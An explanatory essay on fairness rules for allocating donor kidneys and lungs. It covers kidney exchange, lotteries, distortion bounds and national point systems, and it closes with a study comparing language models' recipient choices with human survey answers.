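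Tsukamoto (2026), in *Strategyproof Voluntary Pairwise Exchange with Dichotomous Preferences*, proves that every rule meeting four conditions closely resembles the ranking procedure. The rule must be Pareto efficient and strategy-proof, and a patient must never do worse by bringing an extra willing donor. Finally, if some of the chosen swaps have already taken place, applying the rule again to the remaining patients must not change who gets a kidney, which matters because hospitals spread the operations over days or weeks. The theorem covers only rules that settle on one set of patients, so it doesn't rule out the egalitarian lottery. But a committee that wants all four conditions and rejects lotteries will more or less have to rank its patients, and the theorem doesn't help it decide how. The question still matters in France, Italy, Sweden and India, where programmes use simple two-way swaps.

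### Swaps among three pairs

Roth and his co-authors report that 18% of patients in one Boston hospital's database could take part in two-way swaps, and 27% could get a kidney if larger exchanges were possible. But once three pairs can exchange donors in a circle, efficient sets can treat different numbers of patients, and the fair rules give different results.

In a small example from *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026), patient B can either swap with patient A or join a three-way exchange with patients C and D. If the three-way exchange happens with probability *x* and the swap otherwise, the chance of a transplant is 1 − *x* for A, 1 for B, and *x* each for C and D. The expected number of transplants is 2 + *x*. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the four chances, (1 − *x*)*x*², which gives *x* = 2/3.

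| Rule | A's chance | C's and D's chance | Expected transplants | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 100% | 3 | – |
| Proportional | 33% | 67% | 2.67 | 11% |
| Max-min | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 17% |

Chang and colleagues prove that if a patient belongs to at least one possible two-way or three-way exchange, the allocator can treat that patient by giving up at most three transplants overall. They built 25 pools, each with 200 patient-donor pairs and 10 donors without a paired patient, from the records of an American exchange programme. In about half the pools, the allocator could give every patient who belonged to a possible exchange some chance of a transplant by accepting sets of two-way and three-way exchanges that were at most one transplant short of the maximum.

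Exchange programmes normally run software that returns a single best solution. When several solutions are equally good, the choice depends on details such as the order in which the software reads the data. In the simulated pools, the egalitarian lottery gave pairs whom ordinary software almost always left out about a one-in-five chance of being included.

Shuffling the input to ordinary matching software achieves much of this improvement. The paper also simulates 25 months of arrivals in which unmatched pairs stay in the pool, using two-way swaps and the official American weights. Ordinary software matched about 1,243 pairs, who waited 3.71 months on average. Shuffling its input before each run matched the same number and cut the average wait to 3.53 months, compared with 3.52 under the egalitarian lottery.

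### Patients who are hard to match

Some patients have antibodies against the tissue of most donors, often 80% or more. In 2014 these patients made up roughly 60% of the national kidney exchange pool run by UNOS, compared with about 17% of adults on the list for deceased donors' kidneys. A programme that maximises the number of transplants tends to pass them over, because they fit into few exchanges.

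Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2014), in *Price of Fairness in Kidney Exchange*, measured how many transplants are lost when hard-to-match patients get priority. Their strictest rule maximises the number of hard-to-match patients who receive a transplant, then the total number of transplants. In a theoretical model with very large pools, this rule reduces the total by at most 2/33 (about 6%), and by about 1.5% if blood types are distributed as in the United States.

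They then applied the rule to the first 73 runs of the UNOS exchange, from October 2010 to August 2013. In about half the runs, it matched no fewer patients. On average it matched 4.1% fewer, or about half a patient per run, and in the worst case a third fewer. The loss was never more than four patients, but the real pools were small, so even a few patients could be a large percentage.

Most matches the software proposes don't lead to transplants, because someone falls ill or a later test fails. If each transplant has a 30% chance of going ahead, a two-way swap succeeds 9% of the time and yields 0.18 expected transplants, while a three-way exchange succeeds 2.7% of the time and yields 0.08. Choosing a three-way exchange over a two-way swap to reach a hard-to-match patient can therefore lose more than half the expected benefit. When Dickerson and colleagues let the chance of success vary widely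 between transplants, some runs lost almost all the expected benefit.

McElfresh and Dickerson (2017), in *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange*, prove that strict priority for hard-to-match patients can lose nearly all of the possible transplants once chains are allowed. A chain starts with a donor who has no paired patient, and each recipient's own donor then gives to the next patient. Suppose such a donor could start a chain of 20 transplants among easily matched patients, or give to one hard-to-match patient whose own donor matches nobody. Strict priority chooses the single transplant and loses 95% of the possible transplants. A milder rule, which gives each hard-to-match patient extra weight in the total, has the same problem if the weight is large enough.

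Their alternative adapts the threshold Δ that Hooker and Williams used for health budgets. Let *H* be the total utility of the hard-to-match patients and *L* that of everyone else. The score of a set of exchanges is

- *H* + *L* − Δ, if *L* exceeds *H* by more than Δ
- 2*H*, if the two are within Δ of each other
- *H* + *L* + Δ, if *H* exceeds *L* by more than Δ

The score never differs from the total by more than Δ, so the set with the best score falls short of the largest total by at most 2Δ. A committee can choose the maximum loss it will accept and set Δ to half of that.

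McElfresh and Dickerson tested the rule on 314 UNOS exchanges from 2010 to 2016. With Δ at a tenth of the largest total, the loss stayed within the guaranteed limit of 20%. But when transplants were unlikely to go ahead, hard-to-match patients got nothing in the worst case. A competing rule guaranteed them at least a tenth of the most they could get, though its worst losses grew as transplants became less likely to go ahead.

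The formula may explain why hard-to-match patients could end up with nothing. Suppose one set of exchanges treats 2 hard-to-match patients and 8 others, a second set treats 3 hard-to-match patients and 6 others, and Δ is 1. The scores are 9 and 8, so the allocator chooses the first set, which treats fewer hard-to-match patients. Whenever the others are ahead by more than Δ in both sets, only the total counts. The rule therefore stops favouring hard-to-match patients when they are furthest behind, which is awkward if being behind was the reason for favouring them.

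### Choosing in a random order

Kidneys from deceased donors vary too much for patients to be indifferent among them. Patients or their doctors may find it easier to rank the kidneys than to say how many years of life each would add. *Random serial dictatorship* uses only the rankings. The allocator draws the patients in random order, and each takes their favourite remaining kidney. Nobody can gain by lying about their ranking, because it affects only which kidney they take when their turn comes.

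In the earlier example of a good and a marginal kidney, both patients rank the good one first, so the procedure amounts to a coin toss. The patients gain 11.5 years in total on average, out of a possible 14. The ratio of the possible total to the average total is 1.22 here. Computer scientists call the largest such ratio, over all utilities that fit the rankings, the *distortion* of a rule.

In general, the distortion can be very large. Suppose *n* patients rank *n* kidneys identically, but one patient would gain 20 years from the best kidney and the others would gain at most a few days from any kidney. That patient gets the best kidney one time in *n*, so the distortion is about *n*.

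Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014) get a better bound in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* by rescaling each person's utilities, for example so that the best item is worth 1 and the worst 0. They prove that random serial dictatorship then has a distortion of order √*n*, and that no rule based only on rankings has a distortion of lower order.

An example shows why rankings can't do better. Suppose 100 patients rank 100 kidneys identically. Ten patients would get nearly full value from any of the best ten kidneys, and the other 90 would get it only from the best one. Giving the best ten kidneys to the ten flexible patients produces a total value of about 10. An allocator who sees only the rankings can't identify those patients, so each kidney is equally likely to go to anyone. The best kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, and each of the next nine has a 10% chance of reaching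 a flexible patient. The expected total is 1.9, so the distortion is at least about 5.3. With *n* patients, the same construction gives a distortion of about √*n*/2.

The guarantee for random serial dictatorship also has a short argument. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that the worst cases are those in which every utility is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the best allocation gives *k* patients a kidney worth 1 to them. Each turn disrupts this plan for at most two patients: the one drawn and the one whose planned kidney was just taken. After *t* turns, at least *k* − 2*t* patients can still get their planned kidney, so the chance that the next draw picks one of them is at least (*k* − 2*t*)/*n*. Adding up these chances gives an expected total utility of at least about *k*²/4*n*. The total is also at least 1, since whoever goes first gets their favourite. The larger of these two figures is always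 at least *k*/(2√*n*), so with 100 patients the expected total is at least about 5% of the best total.

Collecting full utilities would not improve the order of this bound if the allocation rule must also give patients no reason to lie. But the bound is for rescaled utilities, which give a patient whose best kidney would add a week of life the same weight as one whose best would add 20 years. A low distortion therefore does not mean that few years of life are lost.

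### A few questions per patient

An allocator can improve on rankings by asking each person how much certain items are worth to them. *Don't Roll the Dice, Ask Twice* (2022) reports that, with *n* people, one question per person cannot bring the distortion below the order of *n*, while on the order of (log *n*)² questions per person can reduce it to a constant. *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, shows that λ questions per person give a distortion of order *n*^(1/λ), and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constant factors, the distortion for 10,000 people is 100 with two questions, 22 with three and 10 with four.

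With two questions, an allocator does only as well as random serial dictatorship does with none, but it needs neither the lottery nor the rescaling. For a transplant service, asking a question would mean forecasting how much one patient would benefit from one kidney. The results suggest that a few well-chosen forecasts per patient could replace a forecast for every pairing of patient and kidney. The answers must be honest, though, and on a scale that lets the allocator add them up.

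Worst-case results also overstate the usual loss. *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) assumes that each person's value for each item is an independent random draw. Under that assumption, a rule that uses only rankings can achieve at least 63% of the best possible total value (a distortion of e/(e − 1), or about 1.58), and no such rule can guarantee more. Patients' gains from kidneys are far from independent, so the loss on a waiting list probably falls between this result and the worst case.

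### Plain lotteries

The simplest rule gives everyone who would benefit the same chance of receiving the organ. Proportional fairness leads to this rule when there is one organ and utility means years gained. Defenders of equal chances usually give a different argument, that when several people have equally strong claims to something only one can have, an equal chance is the closest the allocator can come to treating them equally.

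One objection to a lottery is that patients' claims are not equally strong, because some would gain far more than others. Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini estimate that allocating American kidneys at random adds 3.5 fewer years of life per transplant than a planner could achieve using only patients' recorded characteristics. If that gap held for the roughly 21,000 kidneys that deceased donors provide each year, a lottery would lose more than 70,000 years of life annually.

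A defender of equal lotteries can reply that a patient with a poor prognosis still stands to lose all the life they have left. Patients didn't choose to be old, or to have diabetes as well as kidney failure, and a rule based on prognosis disadvantages them a second time. This is a reason to give such patients some chance of an organ, but it is less clear that their chance should be equal. Harsanyi's impartial observer, who has an equal chance of being either patient, would give a heart to someone who would gain 20 years from it rather than someone who would gain a week, though a 75-year-old who already knows their prognosis might disagree.

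Uncertainty is a better reason for a lottery, but only when patients' forecast gains are similar. On average, a coin toss between two patients loses half the difference between their gains. If the forecasts are 9 and 8.5 years, the loss is three months, far less than the likely error in either forecast. If they are 12 and 3 years, the loss is four and a half years, and few forecasts are inaccurate enough to justify that. Drawing lots only among patients with similar forecasts keeps most of the benefit, but the allocator then has to decide how similar the forecasts must be, and someone will always fall just outside the cutoff.

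A weighted lottery has no such line. If each patient's chance is proportional to their forecast gain, two patients who would gain 8 years and 2 years have chances of 80% and 20%. The expected gain is 6.8 years, compared with 5 from an equal lottery and 8 from always choosing the first patient. Everyone who could benefit has some chance, and a small error in a forecast changes the chances only slightly. However, this lottery again requires forecasts, which gives people a reason to exaggerate the expected gains.

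The objection about medical benefit is weakest in two-way kidney exchange, where a lottery does not reduce the number of transplants. Even so, Roth and colleagues made their proposal conditional on transplant doctors accepting the use of chance. The findings of Chang and colleagues bear on that reluctance, because programmes that run ordinary software already choose between patients arbitrarily, without giving them equal odds.

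## Point systems in use and who sets their weights

Most national transplant services rank patients by adding up points, without drawing lots or asking anyone to report a utility. The Saudi Center for Organ Transplantation (SCOT) has some of the shortest rules for kidneys. Its *Kidney Allocation Policy* (2025) awards points among patients of equal medical urgency for waiting time, tissue match, being a child, and having antibodies against donor tissue. In its example, a 40-year-old man with five years on dialysis, antibodies against half of donors, and a perfect match with the donor on two tissue markers scores 5 + 0.45 + 2 = 7.45.

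That sum counts a perfect match the same as two years on dialysis, and his antibodies the same as about five months. It doesn't include the lowest utility, a product of utilities or a forecast of how long he will live. An allocator who knew every patient's utility could calculate how much a year of waiting should count against a better match, but without that knowledge a committee has to choose the number.

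### The American kidney ranking

The American system has more parts, and most of it dates from December 2014. Once the software has removed incompatible patients, it works roughly like this:

1. Sort patients into priority groups. In the order that Keith and Lessmann (2026), in *Should the Current Zero HLA ABDR-Mismatch Priority in Kidney Allocation System Continue?*, set out, people who need another organ as well as a kidney come first. Then come patients whose antibodies rule out practically every donor, people who once gave a kidney themselves, children, the medically urgent, and patients whose antibodies rule out 98% or 99% of donors. After them come patients with no mismatch on three main tissue markers, some recipients of other organs whose kidneys later failed, and certain patients of blood type B. Everyone else is in the last group.
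2. If the kidney is in the best fifth by KDPI, the donor quality index, move the fifth of adults with the longest expected survival by EPTS ahead of the other adults in the last group.
3. Put patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital ahead of those further away.
4. Rank the patients inside each group by points.

The exact order varies with the kidney's quality and the patient's location. Keith and Lessmann calculate that 30.9% of kidneys go to the priority groups before the main group gets an offer.

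In the main group, a patient earns one point for each year since starting dialysis, plus up to 2 points for matching the donor on a tissue marker called DR and up to 2 for being close to the donor's hospital. Patients also earn points for antibodies, on a sliding scale that depends on their CPRA, which OPTN (2024) defines as the percentage of deceased donors expected to carry a tissue type the patient can't accept.

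Suppose a kidney of middling quality becomes available, and Rosa and Tom are both in the main group.

| | Rosa | Points | Tom | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time since starting dialysis | 6 years | 6 | 3 years | 3 |
| CPRA | 10% | 0 | 87% | 4.05 |
| Mismatches on DR | one | 1 | none | 2 |
| Distance from the donor's hospital | 50 miles | 1.6 | 200 miles | 0.4 |
| Total | | 8.6 | | 9.45 |

Tom gets the offer, although Rosa has waited twice as long. If his CPRA were 84%, he would get 2.46 points for it instead of 4.05, and Rosa would be ahead. If it were 98%, he would leave the main group and Rosa could not overtake him however long she waited. The years either would gain from this kidney don't affect the ranking. They would matter only for a kidney in the best fifth, and only through EPTS. For such a kidney, if Tom were in the top fifth of patients and Rosa were not, he would rank ahead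 of her regardless of points.

The priority groups resemble max-min fairness in one respect, because a larger benefit or a longer wait can't move a patient ahead of someone in a higher group. But a patient's group depends on a category, not on how badly off the patient is. A former donor doing well on dialysis ranks above someone in the last group who is failing fast, unless a doctor has had the second patient classified as medically urgent.

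The antibody scale looks more like proportional fairness. From a CPRA of about 85% upwards, the points equal roughly half the average number of donors needed to find a compatible one. At 95%, a patient needs 20 donors on average and gets 10.8 points, and at 99% a patient needs 100 donors and gets 50 points. The points rise in inverse proportion to a patient's chance of finding a compatible donor, much as proportional fairness weights gains in inverse proportion to utility. The resemblance is only partial, because the software adds these points to waiting time and doesn't multiply anything by a benefit.

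Keith and Lessmann tested whether patients with no mismatch on the three tissue markers should get priority, using data on 122,951 adult kidney transplants between December 2014 and February 2024. Of these, 6,228 went to such patients. Tissue types differ in frequency between ethnic groups, and most donors are white. White patients received 64% of the fully matched kidneys and 33% of the others, while Black patients received 11% and 37%. The matched recipients had spent a median of 1.9 years on dialysis, compared with 3.9 for the other recipients. After adjustment for other differences, 67% of the matched kidneys were still working after seven years, compared with 65% of the rest, and the matched recipients lived no longer than the others. Keith and Lessmann would abolish the priority, which they liken to a lottery in which some people hold better tickets. The weight given to tissue matching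 was originally a proxy for years of benefit, and matching now adds less benefit than it did then.

A patient's points for waiting time depend on the date from which the wait is counted, and that date sometimes rests on an estimate of kidney function. OPTN (2013) announced that patients would get credit for time on dialysis before they joined the list, which stopped penalising those whose doctors registered them late. Patients not yet on dialysis start earning time when their kidney function falls low enough, according to a brochure from Erlanger (2019), a Tennessee hospital. For years, laboratories estimated that function with an equation that included race and overestimated Black patients' kidney function, so they started earning time late. Since January 2023, hospitals have had to correct the dates. The American Kidney Fund's *New Study Confirms Progress Made in Transplant Equity* (2026)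 gives the median correction as 1.7 years, which in this system is 1.7 points, nearly as much as a perfect DR match. A study of 181,314 transplants, described in HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026), found that more Black patients received kidneys after the change.

### Matching by age

A young patient who receives an old kidney will probably outlive it and need another, and an old patient who receives a young kidney may die while it is still working. Countries deal with this differently.

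Britain's current policy, *Kidney Transplantation* (2024), comes from the Kidney Advisory Group of NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT). Patients who match very few donors, and those who have waited more than seven years, come first. For everyone else, the scheme sorts donors and patients into four risk groups each, based mainly on age. When a low-risk kidney becomes available, low-risk patients get 1,000 points and high-risk patients get none, and the reverse holds for a high-risk kidney. Each day of waiting adds 1 point, so the largest possible gap between two patients' risk-group points is equivalent to about 2.7 years of waiting. Before 2019, the scheme instead subtracted half the square of the age difference between donor and patient, so a gap of 10 years was equivalent to losing 50 days of waiting and a gap of 40 years to losing 800.

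Eurotransplant instead runs separate programmes for older and younger donors. In its eight countries, kidneys from donors aged 65 or over go mainly to nearby patients aged 65 or over, ranked by waiting time and without tissue matching. The German simulation mentioned earlier modelled abolishing this programme. The ordinary programme, for younger donors, gives far more weight to tissue matching. A complete match earns 400 points and a year of waiting about 33, so a complete match counts as much as about twelve years of waiting. The Eurotransplant and US systems give a good match very different weights, though nobody has measured patients' utilities in either system.

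Patients can see exactly which pool an age cutoff puts them in, but a 64-year-old and a 65-year-old with the same health end up on different lists. A continuous scale avoids this jump, but few patients could work out their own position.

In 2011, American planners proposed a similar rule that would have sent most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. They dropped it when government lawyers objected that it would probably break the law against age discrimination. The rule for the best fifth of kidneys survived, perhaps because age is only one of the four factors in EPTS. *A Kidney Transplant Support System for Patient-Clinician Shared Decision-Making* (Zhang, Torkel and colleagues, 2025) describes Australia's score, which uses age directly, along with waiting time, tissue match, antibodies and the patient's home state. Australia offers each kidney nationally first and then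 within the state.

### Starting from the shares

Committees usually choose the points and then simulate who would get the kidneys. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis reversed the order in a 2013 paper in *Operations Research*. In their method, the policymaker first lists the requirements for a fair result, such as patients over 60 getting at least 40% of the kidneys. The method then looks for the point system that adds the most years of life while meeting those requirements.

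A small example shows how a limit turns into points. Suppose there are 100 kidneys for 100 younger and 100 older patients. The younger patients' gains are spread evenly from 4 to 14 life-years, and the older patients' from 0 to 10. An allocator who maximises total life-years gives kidneys to everyone who would gain more than 7 years. These 70 younger and 30 older patients gain 990 years in total.

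If at least 40 kidneys must go to older patients, the allocator treats older patients who would gain more than 6 years and younger ones who would gain more than 8, and the total gain falls to 980 years. Moving one more kidney to an older patient would reduce the total by another 2 years, the difference between 8 and 6. Economists call this loss the *shadow price* of the quota. An allocator could get the same result without a quota by adding 2 years to every older patient's forecast and then choosing the 100 patients with the highest scores.

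The full method has four steps:

1. Take records of past patients and donors, forecast the gain for every compatible pair, and find the matching with the largest total that respects the limits.
2. Work out the shadow price of each limit and adjust every forecast accordingly.
3. By statistical regression, find the points for acceptable criteria, such as years on dialysis, that come closest to the adjusted forecasts.
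4. Run the point system through a simulation of the waiting list, because a formula fitted to past matches may not reproduce them exactly.

They compared the result with a formula that American planners were then considering. It scored each patient as

0.8 × (1 − *x*) × life-years gained + (0.8*x* + 0.2) × years on dialysis + 0.04 × CPRA

where *x* runs from 0 for the best kidney to 1 for the worst. Take a young patient who would gain 10 years and has spent 2 on dialysis, and an old one who would gain 4 and has spent 8, neither with antibodies. For the best kidney the young patient scores 8.4 and the old one 4.8. For the worst kidney the scores are 2 and 8. In the middle, at *x* = 0.5, the old patient leads by 6.4 to 5.2.

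Bertsimas and his co-authors found points that added 8% more life-years while using the same criteria and keeping each group's share of the kidneys close to what the planners' formula would have given it. They relied on national patient and donor records and on the planners' survival estimates and simulation software. The 8% figure is therefore subject to the weaknesses of those estimates and that software, including the assumption that patients never become choosier.

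The result still matters because it shows that the planners' numbers produced fewer years of life than were possible, even by the planners' own criteria. In the heart study, by contrast, the gain was only 0.4% once the sickest and the oldest patients were protected. The two studies protected different groups and started from different policies, so the figures don't conflict, but they show that how much a guarantee reduces the gain depends heavily on which guarantee it is.

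The method needs forecasts only to judge efficiency, and an auditor can check its fairness by counting the kidneys each group receives. However, it does not determine which shares are fair. In the comparison, the shares came from the formula the method was meant to improve on, so any group that the formula treated badly would have kept its poor share.

The American network did not adopt the life-years formula. Critics thought its forecasts were too weak and its effect on older patients too harsh. The 2014 system uses forecasts only for the best fifth of kidneys.

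### One score for lungs

Priority groups have sharp edges. A very sick patient 251 miles from the donor ranks below a healthier one 249 miles away. Under *continuous distribution*, which the United States introduced for lungs in March 2023, nobody is in a group. Each patient gets a rating between 0 and 1 on every factor, a weight multiplies each rating, and the sum is a score out of 100. These were the weights at the start:

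| Factor | Largest number of points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Being hard to match, by blood type, height or antibodies | 15 |
| Having been a living donor | 5 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

The previous lung score counted survival without a transplant twice as heavily as survival after one. The new score weights them equally, which shifts priority from the sickest patients towards those expected to do well after a transplant. Distance can now lower a patient's score by at most 10 points, so a large enough difference in urgency outweighs it.

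The lung committee began choosing weights with a public exercise in which doctors, patients and others compared the factors two at a time. For example, if people judge urgency twice as important as access for children and four times as important as easy transport, the weights are 57%, 29% and 14%. Analysts at MIT, including Bertsimas and Trichakis, then used simulation and optimisation to show how different weights would affect deaths, transplants and travel. The committee adjusted the weights until it was satisfied with the results.

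A respondent who says that transport deserves 5% of the weight hasn't said anything definite unless they know the scale on which it is rated. Suppose transport carries 5 points. If its rating falls from 1 to 0 over 5,000 miles, each mile lowers the score by a thousandth of a point. If the rating falls to 0 over 500 miles instead, each mile lowers the score by ten times as much, though the weight is the same. This is the problem of units again, except that here someone has to decide how a mile compares with a month of life. The simulations help because a committee can judge numbers of deaths and transplants more easily than percentages of importance.

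Krynychka and Hartwig (2026), in *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, review early evidence on the new lung score and report that transplant rates rose. These are before-and-after comparisons, and hospitals were also using lungs from more donors during those years, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the score.

The weights were soon corrected because patients with blood type O were at a disadvantage. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while other patients can take those lungs too. HRSA's *Policies* (2025), a list kept by the federal agency that oversees the transplant network, dates the correction to 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch. A year later the network standardised the six-minute walking test that feeds into the score. HRSA reports that the network's board had made further emergency changes by mid-2026.

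A single score lets the committee respond quickly when a group does badly, because it can raise one weight without rebuilding a hierarchy. The drawback is that a vote can change a patient's place in the ranking.

### The kidney version

The network began planning the same change for kidneys with a concept paper in 2021 and requested feedback in 2022, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. By October 2023 the committee had rating scales for every factor and was adjusting the weights with the MIT team. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) lists the committee's concerns at that point as access for patients with high CPRAs, transplant rates for children, and how far the kidneys would travel. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), a group of network staff and MIT researchers, argue in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*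 that the tools for designing these policies had hardly advanced since computer simulation was introduced in 1995.

By then the committee's concern had shifted to efficiency, meaning how to get kidneys to someone before they become unusable. OPTN's *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) spends most of its length on this. A finely graded score can produce a long list of patients separated by hundredths of a point, and it is unclear why a team should call them in exactly that order. In OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), some commenters asked whether such small differences mean anything. One participant said the score closely resembled the life-years formula the community had already rejected.

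According to HRSA's *A Year in Review*, the federal agency then reviewed the practice of letting organs bypass the ranking and told the network to pause related work on continuous distribution until it had corrected the problem. The agency's account still described the pause in mid-2026, and American kidneys are still allocated under the groups and points that decided between Rosa and Tom.

The order of events makes some sense, because new weights would change the ranking, and the ranking has little effect on kidneys allocated out of sequence.

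### Asking the public

If weights stand in for utilities that nobody can measure, they could at least come from the people the system serves. Zhang and colleagues report that surveyed patients tend to favour waiting time, medical urgency and quality of life, which fits poorly with rules designed to add years of life. None of the kidney scores above includes quality of life.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to learn weights from people's choices. They first asked 100 Americans recruited online which facts about patients an allocation policy ought to consider. Eighty named age, though the question had used age as an example. Fifty-three named health behaviour such as diet or drug use, 44 named general health, and 18 named whether the patient had dependants. For each of these factors, a few people said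 a policy should ignore it.

Another 289 people then chose between pairs of imaginary patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. These traits make eight kinds of patient, and everyone judged all 28 possible pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94.0% of comparisons, and the same patient in remission from skin cancer won 76.8%. The healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank won 56.1%, more than the 30-year-old who drank heavily and was in remission, who won 43.5%.

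Freedman and colleagues calculated weights with a standard model in which a patient type chosen over another 90% of the time has nine times its weight. This measures how many people agree, not how much they think is at stake. If everyone slightly preferred the 30-year-old to the 70-year-old, the younger patient would be chosen every time and the model would make that patient's weight enormous, although nobody thought the difference was large. Revealed preference has the same problem with patients' own choices.

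This did little harm in the study because the weights only broke ties between sets of exchanges that treated equally many patients. In simulations, the exact weights hardly mattered once the order of the eight patient types was fixed. Using the order did make a clear difference, mostly to patients whose blood types are hard to match in an exchange. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a demonstration and say that a real programme would have to involve doctors, patients and policymakers.

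### People and language models

Researchers have since used the same survey data to test AI. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' choices of kidney recipients with answers from participants in three earlier survey experiments, including the 289 people above. The study did not test doctors, although Euronews' *Who deserves a transplant?* (September 2026) reported from it that chatbots choose recipients more confidently than human doctors and with less nuance.

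The researchers gave the surveys' questions to nine language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The first test compared two patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants. Nine of the 14 questions changed one fact at a time, and in the other five, different facts favoured different patients. Each model answered the whole set 60 times.

The models mostly agreed with people that the younger patient or the lighter drinker should get the kidney, but they differed on dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, while most people preferred patients with more. The models' choices were also far more uniform. People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models.

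The uniformity is less surprising than it sounds. Sixty runs of one model are more like one person answering sixty times than sixty people answering once, and one person would probably be fairly consistent too. The researchers reply that a hospital using such a system would consult one model repeatedly, so patients would face that model's spread of answers. That is a fair point about deployment, but it doesn't show that any single answer is worse.

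The eight patient types showed a clearer difference. People generally put age ahead of drinking but made exceptions, for instance when the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Each model gave absolute priority to one fact about the patient, much as max-min fairness gives it to the worst-off, so no other fact could outweigh it.

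In another test, each patient was better than the other on some facts, and 150 people had often disagreed about the answer. The models tended to favour the patient who would gain more years or work longer hours after the transplant, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited. When one patient was better in every respect, people and models nearly always agreed.

The researchers also offered a coin toss as an option. People chose it fairly often and the models hardly ever did, and rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", changed little. Proportional fairness recommends a coin toss between two patients with the same forecasts, so a system that never uses one does not follow that rule.

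The researchers took 40 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on 30 of each person's decisions, and tested them on the other 10. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, correctly predicted 58% of choices before training and 77% after, or 45% and 66% when people could also choose to toss a coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same answers did about as well, at 78% and 64%. The trained models started tossing coins, but more than 60% of their tosses were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

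All nine of the original models are more than a year old, and newer ones may answer differently. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) tested whether three models could identify medically suitable pairs, using real records of American donors and waiting patients instead of invented ones. A doctor can check whether a pair is suitable, but not whether 30 years of life should outweigh six years of waiting. A model trained on survey answers would only repeat the opinions of a few hundred online volunteers.
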